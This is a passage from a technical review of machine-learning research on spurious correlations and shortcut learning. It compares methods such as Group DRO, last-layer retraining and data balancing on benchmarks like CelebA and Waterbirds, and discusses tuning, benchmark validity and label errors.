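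A few hundred labelled images may therefore be enough when there are four groups and the researcher knows what to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is harder to meet, because researchers must notice a spurious feature before they can label it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a case with far fewer labels. For most of their datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. They tried five methods, including Group DRO, for correcting ResNet-18 networks that had already learned a shortcut. For most methods, they chose the settings with the highest unbiased accuracy on the validation images.

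With two images in a group, each image is worth 12.5 points of unbiased accuracy. Suppose one network recognises 70% of a rare group and another only 40%. If their errors are independent, the better network scores higher on two images from that group 56% of the time, ties 31% of the time and scores lower 12% of the time.

The results were correspondingly erratic. In one task, the network had to recognise smiling faces, and the spurious feature was the opacity of a watermark. Group DRO had a lower worst-group accuracy with the true group labels (4.8%) than with labels from an automatic clustering method (40.8%), even though only six of the 30 images that the clustering assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the validation data, in which some groups had only two images.

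Accurate labels did not help much on hair colour either. In the version where only blond men were rare, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 43.0%, whereas it usually reaches 80% or more on the full CelebA data. That version had only eight photographs of blond men, too few to represent the group even with accurate labels. The lack of data may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also started from random weights, and Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO only after the networks had learned the shortcut.

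### Which network would each criterion choose?

Shrestha and colleagues used their weighted accuracy, $Acc(\alpha)$, to explore the range of criteria between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. It weights each group in proportion to $p_g^{\alpha}$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data.

In CelebA, the group shares are about 41% for non-blond men, 44% for non-blond women, 14% for blond women and 0.85% for blond men. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are the square roots of these shares, which are 0.64, 0.66, 0.37 and 0.09. They add up to about 1.77, so accuracy on blond men gets 5% of the total weight. The table shows the scores of three methods at several values of $\alpha$, calculated from the group accuracies that Shrestha and colleagues measured.

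| $\alpha$ | Weight of blond men | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 0.85% | 95.1% | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| 0 | 25% | 80.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| −1 | 91% | 47.0% | 75.3% | 81.1% |

A researcher whose validation data has the same mix of groups as the training data would choose standard training. Spectral decoupling is slightly ahead in the 0.5 row and ties with Group DRO in the 0 row, and Group DRO is clearly ahead in the −1 row. The networks are the same in every row, so the ranking depends entirely on how much weight the rare group gets.

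The team applied this idea to tuning in their own experiment. For each method, they trained nine networks with different learning rates and weight decays, used $Acc(\alpha)$ on the validation set to choose one, and repeated the choice for seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most across these choices for reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi. It varied least for IRM and Learning Not to Learn, but neither improved on standard training. For Learning from Failure, accuracy varied widely both on blond men and on everyone else.

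On Biased MNIST, by contrast, almost every method did best at the same learning rate and weight decay, and other values lowered accuracy on both common and rare images. The choice of $\alpha$ should therefore matter less there, because tuning on ordinary validation images would lead to the same settings.

Method-specific settings did not transfer between datasets. For learning from failure, the best exponent $q$ was 0.1 on CelebA, 0.5 on Biased MNIST and 0.7, the default, on GQA-OOD. On CelebA, choosing $q$ based almost entirely on results for blond men might have led to the default, which favoured them at the expense of everyone else. For spectral decoupling, the best penalty strength was 10 on CelebA and 0.001 on the other two datasets.

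### A better-tuned baseline

Tuning also affects the baseline that a new method has to beat. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks to compare standard training with eight methods under the same procedure. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the three with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and ran each with three random seeds.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues | Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues | CelebA, Liu and colleagues | CelebA, Joshi and colleagues |
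|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 80.1% | 47.2% | 78.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| Gain | 14.1 points | 3.0 points | 33.9 points | 2.8 points |

The gain from Just Train Twice nearly disappears, mostly because standard training does much better. SPARE keeps more of its advantage. It again scores 91.6% on Waterbirds, but its gain over standard training falls from 29 points to 11.5.

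However, the strong baseline on CelebA has an average accuracy of only 83.4%, compared with 95.6% in the results of Liu and colleagues. Tuning for the worst group evidently selected a network that makes many more mistakes on the other groups. Just Train Twice had a higher average accuracy, 88.1%, so it is a better compromise than its small gain on the worst group suggests. On Waterbirds, standard training still had an average accuracy of 97.8%.

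Larger gains remain on harder datasets such as SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), each with a typical background. Standard training reached 39.0% accuracy on the worst group, Just Train Twice 57.4% and SPARE 61.6%. Deep feature reweighting scored 66.5%, the best result among methods that don't use group labels for the training data. However, it does use group labels from the validation set, to build the balanced data on which it retrains only the network's last layer.

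The same study casts doubt on treating Group DRO as an upper limit. Sampling equally often from every group, without adjusting for the current losses, beat Group DRO by two to four points on four of the five main datasets. On CelebA, Group DRO was ahead by 0.8 points. Joshi and colleagues suspect that Group DRO's constantly changing weights make training harder when there are many groups.

All the methods were very sensitive to their settings. Even within the recommended ranges, the worst combination of settings had at most 30% of the best combination's worst-group accuracy, so a method that could score 80% might score 24% or less. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead the network, careful tuning raised scores by an average of 23 points above those Li and colleagues had reported, so some of the apparent difficulty of handling multiple shortcuts came from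 tuning.

Such tuning takes a lot of computation. Methods that first infer the groups must repeat that step for each setting of the first stage, then train a final network for each setting of the second. Joshi and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100 times as much computation as other methods. They suggest using a labelled validation set to check how accurately the first stage separates common from rare examples, and training the final network only for the setting that does this best. The accuracy of this separation correlated well with final worst-group accuracy, though less closely for SPARE. Choosing settings this way saves computing time but still requires group labels.

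### Tuning without any group labels

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is accuracy averaged over the classes instead of over all examples. On CelebA, this gives the blond and non-blond classes equal weight. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond class, so their weight in the score rises from 0.85% to 2.9%. Puli and colleagues found that using this criterion instead lowered accuracy on CelebA by 11 points for spectral decoupling and 22 for Just Train Twice.

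Class averages help on CelebA because blond hair is rare. In a dataset with equally common classes, class averages are the same as average accuracy and don't measure reliance on the shortcut. Another option is to validate on inferred groups, as Garg and colleagues do with their classification tree, but a method that infers the wrong groups will also use them to choose its settings.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, replaces group labels with judgements about altered images:

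1. A diffusion model changes an image slightly until the biased network changes its answer.
2. A teacher decides whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image keeps its original label and joins the training data.

For example, the model might make a blond woman look like a man without changing the hair. If the network now classifies the image as "not blond", the teacher disagrees, and the image is added to the training data as an example of a blond man. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees with the network's new prediction. A network that relies on hair should have high feedback accuracy, because only changing the hair can change its prediction. Delzer and Bender therefore used feedback accuracy, without group labels, to decide when to stop training.

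The method had the highest unbiased accuracy in six of nine tests. It raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 67.9% in the version of the hair-colour task where only blond men were rare. But on tissue images from two hospitals, where cancer was rare at only one, unbiased accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The teacher in these tests was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, used in place of a human expert. The method therefore still needs someone to supply knowledge that the biased data lacks, although an expert can judge hair colour without knowing in advance that gender is the spurious feature. Bender also helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful.

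### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

A well-tuned method can still score well on one dataset and poorly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined scores from SubpopBench, in which Yang, Zhang, Katabi and Ghassemi (2023) compared 22 methods. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with that on CelebA and negatively with that on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

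Even on a single dataset, the best-performing method can change from one evaluation to another. When Bell and colleagues ran their own evaluation of the methods, one called LISA came first on Waterbirds.

They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

1. **Standard training fails.** Its accuracy must differ between groups.
2. **The scores separate the methods.** If every method gets about the same worst-group accuracy, the benchmark can't show which is best.
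3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third requirement, which they call convergent validity, needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious feature adds for a given network:

$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{standard network})}$$

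Suppose a standard network assigns a probability of 10% to the correct label for a photograph of a blond man, and a reweighted network assigns it 60%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first is 1.8. A value near zero means reweighting makes little difference, so the spurious feature is probably not the main obstacle. As intended, $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, it also rose when they added noise to the birds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

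The test of convergent validity compares each benchmark's agreement with the others to the difference in $K$. The last column of the table shows how quickly agreement falls as that difference grows (higher is better). The two columns before it show standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
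| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
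| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, using a spurious feature that is too hard for a network to exploit, the continent where the species lives. The negative $K$ for MultiNLI is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting did slightly worse than standard training on that dataset.

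Waterbirds and CelebA pass, which is reassuring because so much of the evidence comes from them. But the test is less strict than it looks, since Bell and colleagues give no thresholds. Animals vs. Plants passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.96, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. Bell and colleagues also made Citybirds by copying Waterbirds but using urban and rural backgrounds. The two benchmarks have the same $K$ and should agree closely by design, which probably raises the convergent validity of both.

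They advise a researcher with a new dataset to compute its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. They tested this by treating eight datasets in turn as the new one. In five of the eight cases, the method chosen this way did at least as well as those chosen by two simpler rules. These rules pick the method with the best average, either over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO, or over only the valid ones, which was resampling.

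The gains are small, however. Averaged over the eight datasets, the closest-benchmark rule scores about 0.3 points higher than using Group DRO on every dataset and about 0.5 points lower than using resampling on every dataset. Most of the shortfall against resampling comes from MetaShift, where the rule selected a method that scored 7.7 points lower. Computing $K$ also requires group labels, so researchers can't use the rule when they don't know what the shortcut is.

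Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, but for a separate reason. It records gender as one of two values assigned by an outside annotator, which they consider harmful to people who don't fit those categories.

### Wrong labels in CelebA

CelebA's labels also limit what its scores can show. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* points out that few studies have checked the labels. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), people checked a sample of them and judged about 85% correct across all forty attributes, many of which are more subjective than hair colour.

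*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found that independent annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of CelebA's 40 attributes. Grey hair was one of the 12, but 17% of the photographs labelled as grey-haired were mislabelled, compared with 3.8% of those labelled as not grey-haired.

If the labels for blond men were as unreliable as those for grey hair, a network that judged every photograph correctly would score only 83% on that group. The best methods now reach about 91%. Either at most about 9% of the labels for blond men are wrong, or networks have learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes, which they could do if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as calling light brown hair blond.

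The rare group is especially vulnerable to such mistakes. The training set has about 67,000 photographs of non-blond men. If annotators had wrongly labelled 1% of these as blond, the 670 mislabelled photographs would make up almost half of the 1,387 labelled "blond" and "male". Mislabelling only about 0.2% would be enough to produce a 9% error rate among the men labelled blond.

The labels are wrong in the other direction too. Puli and colleagues found many blond people labelled "not blond". Once methods score around 90%, a further gain of a point or two may only mean that a network's predictions match the annotators' labels more closely.

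## Do the methods change what a network learns, or only how it uses it?

A network that labels a blond man "not blond" may have failed to learn what blond hair looks like on men, or it may recognise the hair but give more weight to gender. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated the two explanations in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by retraining only a network's last layer, which combines its internal features into logits.

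Their procedure is called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on the biased data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, freeze everything below it, and compute the features of new examples in which all groups are equally common.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these features by logistic regression.

They built the balanced set from validation data by keeping the whole smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group. They fitted the classifier to ten such sets, each with a new random sample, and averaged the weights. On CelebA, each set has only 728 photographs, fewer than the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, so they added a penalty that sets many of the classifier's weights to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.

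| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Same network with a new last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The new last layer matched Group DRO on three of the four datasets without group labels for the training data, though it used the validation set's group labels for fitting as well as tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue for fitting on these labels when they are available, since most other methods need them for tuning anyway. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

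A linear classifier can't create features, so the frozen networks must already have contained enough information about birds and hair. In their work on gradient starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues proved that a strong feature can reduce how much a network uses a weaker one, in a model whose features are fixed from the start. The last-layer retraining results are compatible with that proof, but they contradict the stronger claim that a shortcut keeps the network from learning the core feature at all, at least on these benchmarks.

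Another test on Waterbirds supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The logits for a whole image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so the logits from a misleading background could outweigh those from a bird that the network recognised.

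### How much did the network know beforehand?

These networks learned from ImageNet before training on Waterbirds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new last layer to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% after training on the dataset. With ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, training on Waterbirds raised the score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. High scores on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of what a network can learn while a shortcut is present.

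The joined images from Shah and colleagues provide a better test because Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNet-20 networks on them without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed an item from one of three harder pairs, which were sevens and nines, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could recover the harder feature from the network's learned features almost as well as a network trained without the top digits.

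When the match was perfect, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. Even then, the classifier could separate the sevens from the nines and the coats from the dresses with high accuracy, though it had much more trouble with the cars and trucks, the hardest pair. Shah and colleagues' original finding therefore holds up best in the extreme case they studied, where the correlation was perfect and the core feature was far more complex than the shortcut.

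### Do robust methods learn better features?

Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different methods produce. They trained networks on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, then gave each network a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was initially 90.6% with Group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. With new last layers, standard training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% against 90.0%.

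On every dataset, Group DRO and reweighting beat standard training by at most one or two points after this step. The best Group DRO networks also did no better with a new last layer, except on the satellite images, where the validation data came from later years than the training data. Group DRO apparently improved how the networks used their features, but not the features themselves.

The same seems to be true of the strong weight penalties that Group DRO often needs. Standard training on CelebA had its lowest worst-group accuracy without weight decay, about five points below the best setting. But after last-layer retraining, the network trained without weight decay did best.

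The starting network mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that those with higher average accuracy also did better on the worst group after retraining. A version of ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. ResNet-50 with random starting weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, though the gap was smaller on CelebA.

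Better features alone did not remove the shortcut. Before retraining, none of the networks exceeded 51% accuracy on blond men, CelebA's worst group, even though the most accurate one classified 96.2% of all photographs correctly. Switching to a stronger pretrained network may therefore still produce a classifier that mislabels most blond men.

Izmailov and colleagues did not test spectral decoupling or learning from failure, but they list remedies for gradient starvation among the methods that might improve features. In earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that spectral decoupling still worked when they froze a network's features, so this penalty can help by changing only how the network uses them. Kornblith and colleagues found that a similar penalty did change the features, but made them less useful for other tasks. Learning from failure is a kind of reweighting, so on pretrained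 networks it probably also changes the last layer more than the features.

### When a new last layer is not enough

Standard training can damage the core feature when the labels are noisy. The theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022) requires the core feature to have much less noise than the spurious feature, where a feature's noise is the part of the label it cannot predict. In experiments on joined images, training improved later last-layer retraining when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one and worsened it when the core feature was noisier. The two-class coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues fail this condition, since colour predicts their training labels better than shape does.

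A network may also lose the core feature between its early layers and its last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This result is consistent with the experiment by Tiwari and Shenoy in which vehicles were easier to identify from a network's early layers than from its later ones.

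Even when the core feature survives, it may be mixed with the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied medical data and found that retraining can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious features. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on images that join a digit to a photograph, where the photograph is the core feature. They replaced one half of an image at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. The photograph's share of the effect is

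$$\frac{E_{\text{photo}}}{E_{\text{photo}} + E_{\text{digit}}}$$

If replacing the photograph changes the output by 3 and replacing the digit changes it by 1, the share is 75%.

| Network | Photograph's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
| New last layer and retrained final convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New last layer and attention | 95.2% |
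| Standard training with digits unrelated to the label | 95.6% |

Chew and Wang trace the mixing to a standard step that averages each feature over all locations in the image. Before that step, the same feature may respond to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. After averaging, a linear classifier can only keep or suppress both responses together. Their method replaces the average with an attention module, which learns from balanced data how much weight to give each location. This works well when the shortcut and the core feature are in different places, but weighting locations can't separate a digit's shape from the colour of its strokes.

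Correcting some shortcuts requires changes throughout the network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, so Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. On test images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, the share of decisions that matched the shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%.

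### Is it the retraining or the balanced data?

Last-layer retraining combines a new classifier with better-balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested how much each contributes. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the original training set and the retraining set, while keeping the amount of data constant.

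Training a new last layer produced significant gains only when the data used for that layer was better balanced than the original training data. Worst-group accuracy was also close to that of standard training on all the data at the same balance, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Earlier work had reported gains even when both sets were equally unbalanced, but Hill and colleagues attribute those gains mainly to methods that had balanced the classes.

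They explain automatic feature reweighting in a similar way. This method applies the idea behind learning from failure to the last layer alone. It weights each held-out example in proportion to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the standard network gives the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the size of that class, and $\gamma$ is a tuned setting. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 86 times as much as one from the same class with a probability of 0.99. Rare groups have more low probabilities, so the weights partly balance the groups without labels for them.

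If balance explains so much, balancing the training data should be competitive on its own. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They balanced classes or groups either by drawing from each equally often or by discarding data until all were the same size. All methods used group labels for tuning.

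| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Classes drawn equally often | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Classes cut to equal size | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups drawn equally often | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
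| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Sampling equally from each class did about as well as Just Train Twice or better, with two fewer settings to tune and about half the training time. Most differences between methods given the same information are within the variation between runs. Pezeshki co-wrote the paper, but its comparison doesn't include spectral decoupling, so we can't tell from it how much of that method's gain on CelebA comes from balancing the classes.

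The results for equal-sized groups are remarkable given how little data remains. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. A few hundred images are probably enough for Waterbirds because the network already learned a lot about birds during pretraining.

MultiNLI is the main exception. Its spurious feature, a negation word, occurs in only about 7% of the pairs, and making the groups equal in size would leave just 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing such data hurts more than removing a mild shortcut helps, while Group DRO can respond more flexibly.

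### Why balanced training can collapse

On some datasets, balancing classes by drawing examples from the smaller class more often helps only for a while. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks until the training loss was almost zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing equally from each class made worst-group accuracy collapse during training, until it was no better than without balancing. Giving the smaller class more weight in the loss had the same effect.

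They believe the networks overfit the rare group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is the men among the blond people. In 20 passes over CelebA with balanced classes, a network sees each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and each one of a non-blond person about 12 times. It can memorise the 1,387 photographs of blond men and then return to the shortcut for everybody else.

Discarding data avoids this repetition, but its effect depends on whether the larger class contains a rare group. On CelebA, cutting the non-blond class to the size of the blond class keeps every blond man and more than triples their share of the data. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Worst-group accuracy rose on CelebA and fell on Waterbirds.

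LaBonte and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. They discard part of the larger class, for example until it is twice the size of the smaller one, and then draw from both classes equally often. This was the best form of class balancing on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone was best on CelebA (74.1%). They could identify the best form for each dataset without group labels by picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class.

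Accurate group labels do not prevent the collapse. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a Georgia Tech master's thesis from the same research team, balanced the groups directly. Worst-group accuracy still dropped sharply on CelebA and CivilComments, whether training sampled rare groups more often or gave them more weight. On MultiNLI, it also dropped when rare groups were given more weight. This agrees with the theory that the effect of reweighting fades in networks that can fit every training example.

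### Do larger networks help?

LaBonte and colleagues also compared pretrained networks of different sizes, from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters for images and from 4.4 million to 109 million for text. With suitable class balancing, larger networks generally did better on the worst group. In Zhang's example from Waterbirds, the worst-group score rose from 69.2% for the smallest image network to 81.1% for the largest. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks did no better or did worse on the worst group, although their average accuracy kept rising.

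Those networks are small by current standards. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, all trained on captioned images, as CLIP was. None had been trained on the benchmarks. Each model compared a photograph with descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and chose the class with the closest description. The table shows rank correlations between two properties of the models and their accuracy.

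| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Even the correlation with size on CelebA may have other causes, since larger models often have different training data too. In 26 comparisons where only size differed, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 on the worst group in UrbanCars. Gains and losses on UrbanCars were almost equally common, so size is better described as unreliable than harmful.

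The choice of training data seems to matter more. Models trained on a filtered set of about two billion captioned images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group, while models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but the two averages may cover different network designs. Models trained on another filtered set averaged 86.2% on CelebA, close to Group DRO's score, without being trained on CelebA.

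ImageNet accuracy does not predict these differences well. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Backgrounds and objects may not explain all of the low scores, since a model that misunderstands the descriptions of the car types would also do badly.

Models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on real photographs and kept those that a spurious correlation appeared to cause. The resulting test has 1,364 questions covering 124 types of correlation. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% correctly. The score is low partly because the questions come from a strong model's errors, and newer models may do better. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement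 carried over to situations not in the training examples.

### Do the methods add anything to large pretrained models?

Reweighting based on a biased network's errors can still help. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses the knowledge in image-text models such as CLIP to make a classifier rely more heavily on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this classifier identified more of the worst group than earlier biased networks, with fewer false alarms. The method then trains a linear classifier with less than 0.01% as many parameters as the full model. On five benchmarks, the method outperformed earlier ones that train without group labels.

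*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) uses CLIP to infer the groups from written descriptions of the spurious feature. It then uses a reweighted loss to adjust the prompt, which the model compares with fixed image features. Unlike learning from failure, this requires someone to know what the spurious feature is. Both methods improve how a classifier uses the pretrained image features, so neither can add a core feature that is missing from them.

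The main evidence on logit penalties in pretrained networks is still the comparison by Puli and colleagues, in which spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 and BERT. Those results don't show whether it would improve a model like CLIP, or whether it would add any benefit beyond retraining the last layer on balanced data.
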